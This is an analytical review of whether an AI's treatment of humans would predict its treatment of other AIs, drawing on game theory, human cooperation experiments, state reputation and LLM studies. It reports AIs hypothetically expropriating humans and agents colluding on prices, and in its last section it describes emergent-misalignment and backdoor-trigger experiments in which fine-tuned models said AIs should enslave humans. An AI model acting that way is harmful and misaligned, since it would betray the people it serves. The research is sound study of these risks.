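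The 128 norms that sustain cooperation in this game share two features. When both other players are good, paying in is good and refusing is bad. When exactly one of them is bad, a good player can refuse without losing her reputation. As a hint, the researchers gave the models either a summary of what the leading eight norms have in common, or the goal of sustaining cooperation and deterring free riders, along with a reminder that refusing can sometimes be acceptable. With either hint, the models approved of refusal more often, mainly when both other players were bad. They still seldom approved when only one was bad, perhaps because refusing then also hurts the good player, who would have shared the pot.

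The second hint gave the models much the same goal that Pires and colleagues had used, but it moved them away from image scoring instead of toward it. The obvious difference is that the hint included a statement that refusal could be justified, so the models may have been following the wording of the prompt more than reasoning about which rule works. Neither study included a model released in 2026 or a test in which a model judged an AI that had mistreated a human.

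### Selection by users and developers

AI systems could also acquire rules through competition, without anyone intending to teach them. Vallinder and Hughes argue in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024) that language models acting on someone's behalf already meet the conditions for cultural evolution. These agents differ from one another, they can pass on their behaviour, and users and developers keep the ones that perform well.

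To see what such selection might produce, Vallinder and Hughes had 12 agents play a version of the donation game in which the recipient received twice what the donor gave up. No two agents met more than once. After 12 rounds, the richer half survived, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. Each run lasted ten generations, and each of three models had five runs.

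Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet's agents became more cooperative on average, and they did so in three of the five runs. In those three, first-generation agents gave away, on average, at least half of what they had. In the other two, they gave away 44 and 47 per cent. GPT-4o's agents became less generous over time, and Gemini 1.5 Flash's changed little.

Donors could see what their partner had last given, what the recipient of that gift had given before, and the gift one step further back. One Claude agent in the tenth generation put 76 per cent of the weight on its partner's last gift, 19 per cent on the recipient's earlier gift and 5 per cent on the gift before that. This resembles image scoring more than stern judging, because the agent gave a partner no credit for refusing an ungenerous agent.

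Selection may explain only part of the change. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had read, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. The models seem to have brought different tendencies from training. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) gives another reason to think so, which is that the game has a fixed end and cooperation in such a game is not an equilibrium. A selfish agent that knew which round was last would refuse to help in it, so it would have no reason to help in the round before, and so on back to the start. This argument is weaker because Vallinder and Hughes didn't tell their agents how many rounds there were.

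In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, agents instructed to be self-interested play a repeated donation game, and exchanging gossip can sustain cooperation among them. But these agents also start from language models. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) observes that such work tests whether gossip can coordinate agents that are already capable, not whether agents could discover reputation through training alone.

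The effect of selection on humans depends on who does the selecting. In Vallinder and Hughes' experiment, agents survived by accumulating resources in dealings with copies of the same model, so nothing favoured good treatment of outsiders. In a market, users would probably drop an AI that cheated them, which gives developers a reason to build AIs that treat customers well. That pressure protects people who can take their business elsewhere, but it would do little for people who have nothing to spend, and it would end if AIs stopped depending on customers and developers. Cooperation among AIs could even harm humans. Vallinder and Hughes warn that agents acting for different firms might learn to fix prices together.

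### Conventions that nobody wrote

A group of AIs might also settle on a rule that none of them started with. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) repeatedly paired 24 copies of a language model at random. At each meeting, both agents picked one of ten letters, gaining 100 points each if they picked the same letter and losing 50 if they didn't. The agents remembered only their last five meetings and weren't told they belonged to a larger group. In three of the four models tested, the whole population was using one letter by about the fifteenth round, and the fourth took longer.

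Some letters won more often than others, even when individual agents showed no preference at the start. In one test with only Q and M, Llama 3.1 70B agents initially chose each about half the time, but by their third meeting they leaned toward M. Testing one AI alone might therefore not show which rule a group of them would adopt.

Ashery and colleagues also added agents that always used the other letter. The share of these agents needed to switch everyone else ranged from 2 per cent to 67 per cent, depending on the model and on which letter the population was already using. One such AI in a group of four would be 25 per cent of the group, but the experiment did not include groups that small.

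Letters are much easier to agree on than rules of judgement. It didn't matter to the agents which letter they used, as long as they matched. A rule against trading with anyone who robbed humans would require AIs to give up trade each time they applied it, and an AI that had robbed humans would want a different rule. The experiment, which used models from 2023 and 2024, shows that AIs can reach agreement without a central authority when they all gain equally from it.

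### Whether an AI would keep what it inherited

Yudkowsky and Soares expect training in human honour to fail once an AI becomes superintelligent. They describe the honourable manner of a weaker AI as a mask that still controls much of what it does. A smarter version might regard the weaker one's promises as an adult regards promises made at age four. Even if training gave an AI a lasting preference about keeping deals, they think the preference would be distorted, and the AI could satisfy it better by some means other than letting humans flourish.

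Whether an AI would have reason to drop an inherited rule depends on what it uses the rule for. Suppose AI B has learned to think badly of any AI that robs humans. If B uses the rule only to predict how others will treat it, and finds one that predicts better, it should switch. But if B cares about the humans themselves, finding a better predictor gives it no reason to stop caring. It would judge any proposed change to itself by its current values, so it would have a reason to reject one that made it indifferent to humans. Yudkowsky and Soares' objection would still apply if B cared about something that only resembled human welfare.

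The experiments on language models can't distinguish between these cases. A model may call a donor bad because it has learned that people would say so, even if the judgement has no effect on how it would treat him. Some of the judgements also changed easily when only the prompt was changed. When Pires and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B to consider what would happen if everyone judged as it did, its approval of people who helped a good recipient fell from 85 to 2 per cent. The same request hardly changed Qwen 2.5 7B's judgements. None of these experiments let a model rewrite its own values or retrain itself, so they don't settle whether an AI that could do so would keep the rules it had inherited.

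## How much a purely predictive rule would weigh treatment of humans

An AI that used a predictive rule would count how another AI treated humans only if that improved its forecasts. The size of the improvement depends on what kinds of AI exist and on what the first AI already knows.

### Measuring the weight

Suppose AI B wants to know whether AI A will treat it well. Let E stand for everything B knows about A apart from how A treated the weak. The weight of that treatment in B's predictive rule is

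P(A treats B well | A treated the weak well, E) − P(A treats B well | A mistreated the weak, E),

where the vertical bar means "given that". With a weight of 0.3, A is 30 percentage points more likely to treat B well if it treated the weak well. With a weight of zero, B's rule ignores humans altogether. The weight could even be negative, for instance if AIs that were kind to humans tended to side with them against other AIs.

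E has to be the same in both terms, or B might credit A's treatment of humans with something B had learned another way. For example, if the AIs that treat humans well are also the ones that have traded fairly with B for years, that history may explain the whole difference.

Suppose there are three types of AI, and an AI's type alone determines how likely it is to treat each party well.

| Type | Treats the weak well | Treats the strong well |
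|---|---|---|
| General cooperator | 95% | 95% |
| Selective agent | 10% | 95% |
| General exploiter | 10% | 10% |

B is strong and knows how common each type is, but not which type A is. General exploiters always make up 20 per cent of AIs. The percentages are invented for illustration.

Suppose general cooperators and selective agents make up 40 per cent each. Out of 100 AIs, 56 would mistreat the weak: 2 general cooperators, 36 selective agents and 18 general exploiters. About 38 of those 56, or 68 per cent, would treat B well. Of the 44 that treated the weak well, about 40, or 91 per cent, would treat B well. The weight is the difference, about 0.23, and it depends heavily on the share of selective agents.

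| Selective agents | General cooperators | Chance of treating B well after treating the weak well | Chance of treating B well after mistreating the weak | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 93% | 25% | 0.67 |
| 40% | 40% | 91% | 68% | 0.23 |
| 76% | 4% | 82% | 77% | 0.05 |

The weight falls because B only needs to know whether A is a general exploiter, since the other two types would treat B equally well. With no selective agents, 82 per cent of the AIs that mistreat the weak are general exploiters. When 76 per cent of all AIs are selective agents, only 21 per cent of those that mistreat the weak are general exploiters, barely above the 20 per cent chance B would have assigned before knowing anything about A.

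A small weight seldom changes what B does. Suppose B gains 1 from a deal if A treats it well and loses L if A doesn't. B should accept if the odds that A will treat it well are better than L to 1. If no agents are selective, A's treatment of the weak determines whether B accepts whenever L is between about 0.3 and 13, but if 76 per cent are selective, it does so only when L is between 3.4 and 4.7.

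### When other evidence makes the record useless

Suppose B learns for certain that A is not a general exploiter. A must then be a general cooperator or a selective agent, and either would treat B well 95 per cent of the time. A's treatment of humans still helps B tell which of the two A is, but B's forecast is 95 per cent either way, so a purely predictive rule gives that treatment zero weight. This is known as screening off, where one piece of evidence makes another uninformative about the outcome being predicted.

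This can happen even when B isn't certain. In the case with 40 per cent selective agents, the weight starts at 0.23, drops to about 0.04 after A has dealt fairly with B once, and drops to about 0.004 after A has done so twice.

Fair dealing is strong evidence here only because general exploiters rarely treat the strong well. A patient exploiter might deal fairly in small matters and wait for a large one. If general exploiters dealt fairly with B 90 per cent of the time when little was at stake, the weight would still be about 0.16 after ten fair dealings. A's treatment of humans would then give B evidence about large matters that years of small trades had not provided.

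### What exploiting the defenceless reveals

An act is evidence about an agent's type only if some types are more likely to do it than others. Suppose A cares only about its own gains. It takes land from humans because they can't stop it, and it leaves B's land alone because B would retaliate. If B already knew this about A, it could have predicted both choices. If B didn't know, it learns that A probably isn't the kind of AI that spares humans for their own sake, but A still has the same reason to leave B alone.

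Yudkowsky and Soares describe such an agent in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They compare it to a used-car salesman who is honest with mechanics, because mechanics can tell whether a car works, and cheats anyone who looks gullible. They use the comparison to explain why humans shouldn't rely on an AI's promises. It also implies that a mechanic who hears that the salesman sold a neighbour a broken car has little new reason to fear buying one, since he can still check the engine.

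He has reason to be careful about anything he can't check. Similarly, B can use A's treatment of humans to judge how A might behave if B could no longer retaliate or detect cheating.

Kindness to humans is more revealing, because an AI that cared only about its own gains would have little reason to show it. When 76 per cent of AIs are selective agents, only 4 per cent are general cooperators, but general cooperators make up 28 per cent of the AIs that treat the weak well. But B's estimate of the chance that it will be treated well itself rises only from 78 to 82 per cent, because selective agents would also treat B well.

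### Observers who use Bayes' rule

Some models of cooperation already include observers who update their beliefs with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, built an agent, the Bayesian Reciprocator, that infers from others' behavior whose welfare they care about. It values another player's payoff in proportion to its confidence that the player values people in the same way it does.

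In one set of simulations, no two of the ten players met more than once, and the payoffs of their games kept changing. When players could see enough of one another's games, the Bayesian Reciprocator became the most common type of player. But selfish players won if observers misread at least 7.5 per cent of what they saw.

The Bayesian Reciprocator gives a lot of weight to how players treat third parties, and this helped it in these simulations. But its only rivals were selfish players, who valued nobody else's payoff, and altruists, who valued everyone's equally. No player treated the strong fairly while exploiting the weak, so the contest resembled the case with no selective agents.

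The Bayesian Reciprocator is selective in another way. It stops caring about anyone it is sure belongs to a different type, so Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues call it a parochial cooperator. If Alice refuses to help Bob after he has refused to help her, Bob can't tell whether she is selfish or a Bayesian Reciprocator. If an AI robbed a human, observers who thought it regarded the human as a different type would be similarly unsure whether the AI was selfish or a Bayesian Reciprocator.

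It isn't obvious that a purely predictive rule would give weight to how an AI treats humans. In the simulations, each player began by giving every other player an even chance of being the same type as itself. A human who had never done anything an AI could judge would keep that even chance, so her losses would count half as much as the AI's own gains. That would protect her from theft whenever she stood to lose more than twice what the thief would gain. But a superintelligence need not start from an even chance, and it might know enough about humans to rule out their being the same type as itself.

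Morsky, Plotkin and Akçay (2024), in *Indirect reciprocity with Bayesian reasoning and biases*, apply Bayes' rule to the donation game. Their observers know that donors sometimes fail to help when they meant to, and that observers sometimes misread what happened. Suppose an observer sees a donor refuse a good recipient. Let s be the share of donors who are good, m the chance of seeing a refusal when the donor meant to help, and n the chance of seeing one when she meant to refuse. The probability that she is good is then

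m × s / (m × s + n × (1 − s)).

If 80 per cent of donors are good and both kinds of error happen 1 per cent of the time, the chance that a donor who appears to have behaved badly is actually good is about 7 per cent. If both errors happen 10 per cent of the time, the chance rises to 44 per cent, and the observer should be much slower to condemn her.

This more careful reasoning usually led to less cooperation than taking each observation at face value, though not under image scoring. Under shunning, the more careful reasoning drove everyone's reputation to zero. AIs that reasoned well about errors might therefore cooperate less, unless they also changed the rule they applied.

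Bayes' rule doesn't settle whether treatment of humans counts, either. The observers in this model infer whether a donor meant to do what is good under the norm, and for most norms they need the recipient's reputation to infer this. They don't consider whether a donor who refuses to help one kind of recipient would also refuse to help the observers themselves.

### When misconduct in one relationship damages others

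In the three-type example, each AI behaves the same whatever others think of it. But some agents behave well partly to protect their reputation, and have less reason to do so once they lose it. Economists have studied this in government debt.

Lenders have few ways to force a foreign government to repay. The economists Bulow and Rogoff argued in 1989 that the fear of losing future loans isn't enough to make a government repay, because it can default, save the money abroad and pay for its own projects from then on. Cole and Kehoe (1997), in *Models of Sovereign Debt*, replied that a default might also damage the government's other relationships. They call a reputation partial if conduct in one kind of relationship affects trust only there, and general if a government that proves untrustworthy in one relationship also loses trust in others.

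Their example is Peru, where in 1985 President Alan García limited foreign debt payments to 10 per cent of exports and revoked the contracts of foreign oil companies. Investors moved money out of the country faster, and in 1987 García announced a plan to nationalise the banks and insurance companies.

The government in their model borrows from bankers and hires workers. It is either normal, caring only about what it consumes, or honest, in which case it also suffers greatly if it breaks a contract with either group. A default on the bankers therefore shows the workers that the government is normal. The game has a known last period, so workers refuse to work for any government they know to be normal, for the same reason that selfish agents refuse to help in a donation game with a known end.

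A tiny chance that the government is honest is enough to make this threat effective. If the game is long and the government patient, even a normal government keeps both promises until near the end. Until then, workers can be sure of their pay as long as the government has repaid its bankers. Once it has defaulted, they can expect nothing, because a normal government no longer has a reason to pay them. The government's treatment of bankers therefore has a weight close to 1 in the workers' forecasts, even though hardly any governments are honest.

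If AIs were in a similar position, an AI that robbed humans could lose its peers' trust even if very few AIs cared about humans. But the model assumes that the honest type hates breaking both kinds of contract, and Cole and Kehoe accept that other kinds of uncertainty about the government would not link the two relationships. They also say, without a formal proof, that one type that hates breaking both is enough to link them, whatever other types exist.

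That is less clear if some governments hate cheating workers but don't mind defaulting on bankers. After a default, workers could still hope they were dealing with such a government, and might keep working. Similarly, if some AIs hated cheating other AIs but didn't mind robbing humans, B could still hope that A was one of them.

The known last period also matters, because if A and B expected to keep trading with no fixed end, B could deter A by threatening to stop trading, whatever A had done to humans. In the earlier calculation for four AIs, that threat was easily enough to deter A.

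In a companion article in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis' *Quarterly Review*, Cole and Kehoe add that the other relationship has to bring lasting benefits. If it is just a second set of loans, the government can default on both, and both kinds of lending collapse. Likewise, an AI would spare humans to protect its reputation only if its peers' trust was worth more to it in the long run than whatever it could take from the humans.

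More recent work also assumes the link between relationships. *Reputational Spillovers* (Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser, 2026) studies a central player who bargains with two opponents at once. Each player may be a stubborn type who never gives in. The central player is stubborn in both disputes or in neither, so if she gives in to one opponent, the other learns that she isn't stubborn.

This link never makes her better off than two separate disputes would, and it sometimes makes her worse off. The opponent who is least likely to be stubborn can gain from it, especially when she has more at stake in the other dispute. This benefit may not extend to humans, because even the weaker opponent can delay a settlement until she gives in, which humans couldn't do if an AI could simply take their property.

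### The farmer and the hen

In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, another page of their book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI that took human property would not look like a thief to its peers, any more than a man who takes eggs from a hen in his barn looks like a thief to us.

1. Humans could not put up much of a fight or offer AIs enough to be worth including in a treaty.
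2. AIs would therefore much prefer an arrangement that protected their own property and left humans out.
3. An AI can respect other AIs' property and not humans' without any contradiction.
4. AIs that deal fairly with their peers would take from humans about as readily as AIs that cheat their peers.
5. So when B sees A take human property, B learns almost nothing about how A will treat B.

Yudkowsky and Soares don't state step 4, but their argument depends on it, because step 3 shows only that selective agents are possible, for which there is good evidence. Researchers at their institute studied programs that could read one another's code, and designed one, PrudentBot, that cooperates with programs that provably cooperate with it, except for certain "suckers", which it exploits.

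B learns almost nothing only if selective agents are also common. The hen example is persuasive because honest farmers take eggs too. Suppose one farmer in 20 is a thief, and nearly all thieves take eggs. If nearly all honest farmers do as well, a farmer who takes eggs still has a one in 20 chance of being a thief. If only one in ten honest farmers took eggs, that chance would be about one in three.

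Whether AIs resemble the farmers depends partly on what they value. Under Step 2, an AI that doesn't care about humans has a reason to take from them. Yudkowsky and Soares expect almost no superintelligence to care about humans, which would make general cooperators very rare. If developers did build AIs that cared, an AI that robbed humans would stand out, and its peers would have more reason to worry about it. A predictive rule would therefore give the treatment of humans more weight if most AIs already treated them well than if most didn't, even though humans would need more protection in the second case.

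Guive Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights* (2026), reaches the opposite conclusion, in four steps.

1. AIs won't coordinate perfectly, because they may hide information from one another and can't always bind their future selves.
2. They will therefore still predict one another's future behaviour from past behaviour.
3. An AI that sees others take humans' property can't be sure that they will stop there.
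4. So each AI would treat the expropriation of humans as a warning about its own property.

Yudkowsky and Soares would dispute step 1, because they think AIs might be able to inspect one another's minds. But they could accept step 2 and still reject the conclusion. Even if B predicts from past behaviour, it has to decide which past behaviour is relevant, and we can't predict much about how a farmer will treat his neighbours from how he treats his hens. The conclusion depends on step 3, which would be false if everyone knew that A took only from humans.

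Assadi's warning is also partly about the group. If several AIs rob humans together, they all have the same mark on their records, so B can't use it to tell them apart. B might still fear that the group would later turn on one of its own members. The weight defined earlier doesn't capture that fear, because it compares AIs that mistreated the weak with AIs that didn't.

Both sides cite the treatment of Native Americans. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the European powers that broke treaties had little reputation to lose, because other governments already did not fully trust them. Assadi argues that President Andrew Jackson's administration, by removing the Cherokees from their lands despite treaties, made it much harder for other tribes to take American offers seriously and worsened costly wars.

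Both accounts can be true. In Assadi's example, the observers who learned a lesson were other tribes, who could expect the same treatment. Neither account describes powerful governments losing trust in one another.

### Where a selective agent draws the line

The two sides therefore have a factual disagreement about how common selective agents would be and how sharply those agents would separate humans from AIs. Assadi considers three ways AIs might restrict property rights. They might recognise the rights of only a single superintelligence, only agents with superhuman skill at coordinating, or only AIs.

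He thinks expropriation is more likely if a separate and extremely powerful society of AIs suddenly encounters human society. If many kinds of AI develop gradually and work alongside humans in the same organisations, he expects it to be harder to draw a line based on skill at coordinating.

An unclear line between strong and weak matters to B because selective agents might treat B as they treat the weak. Suppose they do so with some probability, either because they misjudge B's strength or because B has become weaker. The weights in the three-type example then change as follows.

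| Selective agents | B is always on the safe side | B has a 30% chance of being on the wrong side | B is always on the wrong side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 40% | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.70 |
| 76% | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.24 |

B has more reason to care how A treats humans if B might one day be as defenceless as they are. But when most AIs are selective, a blurred line mainly makes B warier of all AIs. If 76 per cent of AIs are selective and B has a 30 per cent chance of falling on the wrong side of the line, B can expect an AI it knows nothing about to treat it well 59 per cent of the time, down from 78 per cent with a sharp line. Learning that this AI mistreated humans lowers B's forecast only to 57 per cent.

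B could learn more about whom A treats fairly by watching A's behavior toward AIs too weak to retaliate. If A robs humans but deals fairly with obsolete AIs, A probably distinguishes between humans and AIs, so B has less to fear from growing weaker. If A robs both, B can rely on fair treatment only while it stays strong.

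## Whether conduct toward the weak predicts conduct toward equals

Some AIs might be selective agents, which deal fairly with the strong and exploit the weak. The more common such agents are, the less an AI's treatment of humans reveals about how it would treat its equals. No superintelligences exist to study, but there is evidence about people, states and current language models.

### Generous people in other games

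Psychologists and economists often measure generosity with the dictator game. One person receives money and decides how much to give to a stranger, who can't respond. This is the nearest laboratory equivalent of dealing with someone weak. If the same people then play other games, researchers can see whether generous dictators also treat other partners well.

In *Humans Display a 'Cooperative Phenotype'*, Peysakhovich, Nowak and Rand (2014) had 576 people play the dictator game, the trust game and the public goods game online, one round of each. In the trust game, one player can send money to another, who receives a larger amount and decides how much to return. In the public goods game, members of a group pay into a pot that grows and is then shared equally. People who were generous in one game tended to be generous in the others. The researchers concluded that people differ in a general and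 lasting willingness to give something up to benefit others, which they called the cooperative phenotype.

Later studies mostly agree on the direction of the relationship but not on its strength. *Extending the Cooperative Phenotype* (Reigstad, Strømland and Tinghög, 2017) used a representative panel of Norwegians and samples from Sweden, Austria and the United States. In *Does Cooperation in the Laboratory Reflect the Operation of a Broad Trait?* (McAuliffe, Forster and colleagues, 2018), 276 people in Miami made six decisions in each role, and a statistical model was then used to remove random variation between rounds. *Cooperation is not rewarded by friendship* (Samu, Piras and colleagues, 2025) tested 405 Italian schoolchildren aged about ten.

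The table shows the correlation, r, between giving in the dictator game and behaviour in another game, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The last column converts r into a forecast of how much likelier people who gave more than most are to cooperate more than most in the other game, compared with people who gave less than most. If both kinds of behaviour follow a bell curve, this difference in probability is 2 × arcsin(r)/π. It is the weight defined earlier, for an observer who knows nothing else about the person.

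| Study | People | Other game | Correlation | Gap in the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reigstad and colleagues, Norway | 915 | Prisoner's dilemma | 0.05 | 3 points |
| Reigstad and colleagues, other countries | 1,101 | Public goods | 0.21 | 14 points |
| Reigstad and colleagues, Norway | 605 | Public goods | 0.22 | 14 points |
| Samu and colleagues | 405 | Public goods | 0.34 | 22 points |
| McAuliffe and colleagues | 276 | Money returned in the trust game | 0.56 | 38 points |
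| Samu and colleagues | 405 | Trust game | 0.61 | 42 points |

Some of the spread comes from how the researchers measured behaviour. A single decision is a poor guide to a person's habits. *Improving the measurement of prosociality through aggregation of game behavior* (Haesevoets, Reinders Folmer and Van Hiel, 2022) describes an experiment with 16 versions of the prisoner's dilemma. Choices in any two versions had an average correlation of only 0.36, but all 16 together gave a very consistent measure of how cooperative someone was. An AI that could see millions of another AI's dealings with humans would have a much better measure than one dictator game provides, so McAuliffe and colleagues' 0.56 may be a fairer comparison than the Norwegian figures. The children's 0.61 is harder to interpret because they played the two games one after the other and started with 100 tokens in each, so some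 may simply have repeated a number.

A longer record doesn't help if the two situations are too different. Haesevoets and colleagues report an average correlation of 0.31 among five games in which cooperating increases the total payoff. When they add the dictator game and the ultimatum game, in which the recipient can reject an offer and leave both players with nothing, the average drops to 0.22. This implies an average correlation of about 0.14 for pairs that include at least one of those two games.

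The relationship is also weaker outside the laboratory. McAuliffe and colleagues asked friends, relatives and partners to rate participants' character. Giving in the dictator game had a correlation of 0.03 with rated altruism and 0.14 with rated trustworthiness. What the dictator and trust games had in common was more strongly correlated with rated trustworthiness, at 0.33. The correlation fell to 0.24 when the researchers used decisions from a second session at least a week later.

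*Unravelling the many facets of human cooperation in an experimental study* (Rostovtseva, Puurtinen and colleagues, 2023) repeated much of the 2014 experiment in person, with 176 people and stakes more than 20 times as high. People who were more generous again tended to be more trusting and trustworthy. But two underlying tendencies accounted for only about 40 per cent of the variation in people's choices, compared with 79 per cent in 2014. The two studies used different statistical methods, which may explain part of the difference.

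In both studies, willingness to punish was separate from generosity. In Norway, Reigstad and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.04 between the two. If AIs were similar, B could not tell from A's kindness to humans how harshly A would retaliate in a dispute.

### When the partner can hit back

Unlike people dealing with an equal, the players in the table's games did not have to worry about retaliation. They were anonymous and met once, and a player who sent money in the trust game had no way to get it back. The table therefore shows mainly that people who are generous to one defenceless stranger tend to be generous to another.

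*Who Cooperates in Repeated Games* (Dreber, Fudenberg and Rand, 2014) comes closer to that case. In the study, 278 people, mostly students in the Boston area, played a prisoner's dilemma repeatedly with the same partner. Each round had a seven in eight chance of being followed by another, so a player who defected could expect the partner to retaliate. The computer also reversed one choice in eight at random, so players couldn't tell whether a partner's defection was deliberate. Afterwards, each participant divided $6 with a stranger who would be recruited later.

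The researchers varied how much a cooperator's partner received. When a cooperator gave up 2 units to give the partner 3, a selfish player did best by always defecting. People who gave something in the dictator game then cooperated an estimated 16 percentage points more often than people who gave nothing. When the partner received between 4 and 8 units, cooperating could benefit even selfish players. The estimated difference was then only 4 points, which could easily have been chance, and the people who gave nothing were, if anything, less likely to always defect.

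Participants' explanations fit this result. Most said that earning more in the long run was a stronger reason to cooperate than helping the partner or doing the right thing. When cooperation paid, generous and selfish people both had a reason to cooperate, so knowing whether a partner was generous or selfish didn't help much in predicting whether they would cooperate.

This is close to how a selective agent behaves, and it is the best human evidence for Yudkowsky and Soares' view that an AI could rob humans and still deal fairly with its peers. It isn't conclusive, because only 72 people played the version in which cooperating wasn't in their interest, and the difference between the two effects was statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for characteristics such as age and gender.

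Other evidence suggests that conduct toward the weak does predict conduct toward equals. In *Cooperation across multiple game theoretical paradigms is increased by fear* (2021), people who gave more in the dictator game, where the recipient has no say, also made higher offers in the ultimatum game, where the recipient can reject the offer and leave both players with nothing. Some people may therefore treat the powerful and the powerless well for the same reason. But everyone making an offer in the ultimatum game also has a selfish reason to avoid a very low one, so the result doesn't show that kindness to the weak would help predict conduct toward those who can retaliate much more strongly.

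### What states infer from one another

States resemble superintelligences in ways that students don't. There are few of them, some are very powerful, and their leaders can decide for themselves which past conduct is relevant.

Downs and Jones (2002), in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law*, argue that a state has many reputations instead of one. If it breaks an agreement, other states should doubt it mainly in agreements that it values no more than the broken one and that the same kinds of pressure would tempt it to break. A government that abandons a minor environmental treaty because compliance has become expensive gives its allies little reason to think it would abandon them in a war.

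If AI A broke a promise to humans, AI B could learn only a limited amount from this about how A would treat it. A might have broken the promise because humans could do nothing about it, whereas B could. A would also probably value its agreements with B much more, since B has more to offer. But B should worry about any agreement that A values as little as it valued that promise.

Most research on states' reputations concerns resolve, or willingness to fight, rather than honesty. In *Reputation and International Politics*, Mercer (1996) studies three crises before the First World War and argues that leaders tend to attribute another state's actions to its character when they dislike them and to its circumstances when they like them. Leaders therefore see an adversary as resolute when it stands firm, but think it had no choice when it backs down. If AIs judged this way, B would be more likely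 to see A's seizure of human land as a sign of bad character when B disliked the outcome. An AI that was good at forecasting would try to correct for this bias.

Press (2005), in *Calculating Credibility*, looked at German leaders' assessments of Britain and France before the Second World War, and at later crises over Berlin and Cuba. He found that leaders judged a threat's credibility by whether the other side had the power to carry it out and enough at stake to do so, and paid little attention to whether it had kept its word before. If superintelligences reasoned similarly, B would look at what A could gain by attacking it now, and A's history with humans would hardly matter.

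Later statistical work suggests that records matter somewhat. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo (2015), in *Revisiting Reputation*, found that states that had backed down in past disputes were more likely to face new challenges. Gibler (2008), in *The Costs of Reneging*, found that breaking alliance commitments made it harder to form new alliances. These results could be reconciled with Press's if records matter less in a crisis, when leaders can study the case closely, than when leaders are choosing whom to challenge or ally with.

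In both newer studies, however, the past conduct resembles the conduct observers want to predict. States that broke alliances had trouble forming new ones, and states that yielded in disputes faced more disputes. Neither study tests whether a state that mistreats people who can't resist loses the trust of other powerful states.

### Who learned from broken treaties

The treatment of Native Americans comes closer to that test, since powerful states were watching. Guive Assadi contrasts Jackson's removal of the Cherokees with President Jefferson's earlier policy. Jefferson wanted tribes to farm more intensively. They would then need less land, and he hoped they would give up the rest. The Cherokees and others largely went along with this. Assadi attributes Jackson's change of course partly to racist ideology and partly to the government's inability to keep white settlers off Cherokee land.

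Assadi gives no example of a tribe that rejected American terms because of the removal, but distrusting those terms would have been sensible. Settlers also wanted other tribes' land, so under Downs and Jones' conditions the removal should have cast doubt on American agreements with those tribes in particular.

European powers' treatment of tribes varied enough for other tribes to learn from it. Yudkowsky and Soares note in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that these powers mostly kept some of their agreements, and that some of the tribes involved still exist. If every power had broken every treaty, another breach would not have helped a tribe decide which power to trust.

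Britain's conduct suggests that a rival power inferred much less from how the United States treated the tribes. In the Treaty of Ghent, which ended the War of 1812, the United States promised Britain, which had fought alongside several tribes, that it would restore the lands and rights that tribes had held in 1811. The United States did not give back the land it had taken from the Creeks, and Britain didn't force it to. Within four years of the treaty, the two governments had agreed to limit their warships on the Great Lakes and to draw a long stretch of the border between the United States and British North America.

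In this case, the United States failed to keep a promise it had made directly to a powerful state, but this didn't prevent further agreements. Britain may have concluded that the United States would break promises about Native Americans but keep promises that protected British territory. Britain could also enforce the later agreements, so it had less need for trust. And because Britain was taking land from indigenous peoples elsewhere, it had little reason to think this behaviour made the American government unusually dishonest.

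Mexico would have had more reason to worry. It was a recognised state, but weaker than the United States, and it held land that American settlers wanted. Between 1845 and 1848, the United States annexed Texas and took California and much of the present-day Southwest in a war. Its treatment of the tribes was therefore a better guide to how it would treat Mexico than to how it would treat Britain. Similarly, an AI of middling power might learn more from how humans were treated than the strongest AI would.

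Yudkowsky and Soares also mention people who rose to power and betrayed their backers once they no longer needed them. Those backers had once been useful or dangerous, unlike humans who had never had anything an AI wanted. An AI's current allies could therefore learn more from how it treats former allies than from how it treats humans, because it might stop needing them too.

These cases can't show how often states are selective, because historians know most about the treaties that mattered, and a state's dealings with rivals depend on more than trust. But the British example makes it hard to assume that powerful observers will see the robbery of weaker parties as a warning that they could be treated the same way.

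### When narrow misconduct spreads in language models

Misconduct that a language model learns in one task can spread to unrelated tasks. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which the assistant wrote code with a security flaw and didn't tell the user. They then asked the trained model questions that had nothing to do with code.

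GPT-4o trained on insecure code gave "misaligned" answers about 20 per cent of the time on a set of questions chosen to bring out the effect. For instance, it gave dangerous advice or said that AIs should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o never gave such answers to these questions. On a larger set of questions that the researchers had fixed in advance, the trained model's rate was about 6 per cent. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) reports rates of up to 40 per cent after training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports instead of insecure code.

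An AI that learned to exploit users in one narrow task also behaved worse in tasks its training had not covered. These results count against assuming that AIs will be selective by default, meaning that their misconduct won't spread. If learning to rob humans had the same effect on a more powerful AI, its peers would have good reason to be wary of it.

But the experiments don't include any equals. Humans are the victims of the insecure code and the bad advice, and the later questions mostly concern what the model would say or do to humans. A model that moves from one way of harming humans to another could still treat other AIs well. An answer that AIs should rule humans might even suggest that the model would side with other AIs.

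Betley and colleagues also found that the spread depended on the context of the misconduct. When they trained a model on the same insecure code, but had the user in each example request it for a computer security class, the model did not become misaligned. A plausible explanation is that the original examples taught the model to act like someone who deceives people, while the classroom examples taught it to act like a helpful teacher. If so, the effect of robbing humans would depend on how an AI understood what it was doing. Robbing them might make it a worse partner to everyone if it saw itself as cheating a partner, but perhaps not if it saw humans the way Yudkowsky and Soares' farmer sees his hens.

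Developers can also train a model to misbehave only under certain conditions. In another experiment, Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code only when a particular phrase appeared in the prompt. The model then gave misaligned answers almost only when the phrase was present. The phrase had no meaning of its own, so a model could presumably learn to behave differently toward humans and AIs.

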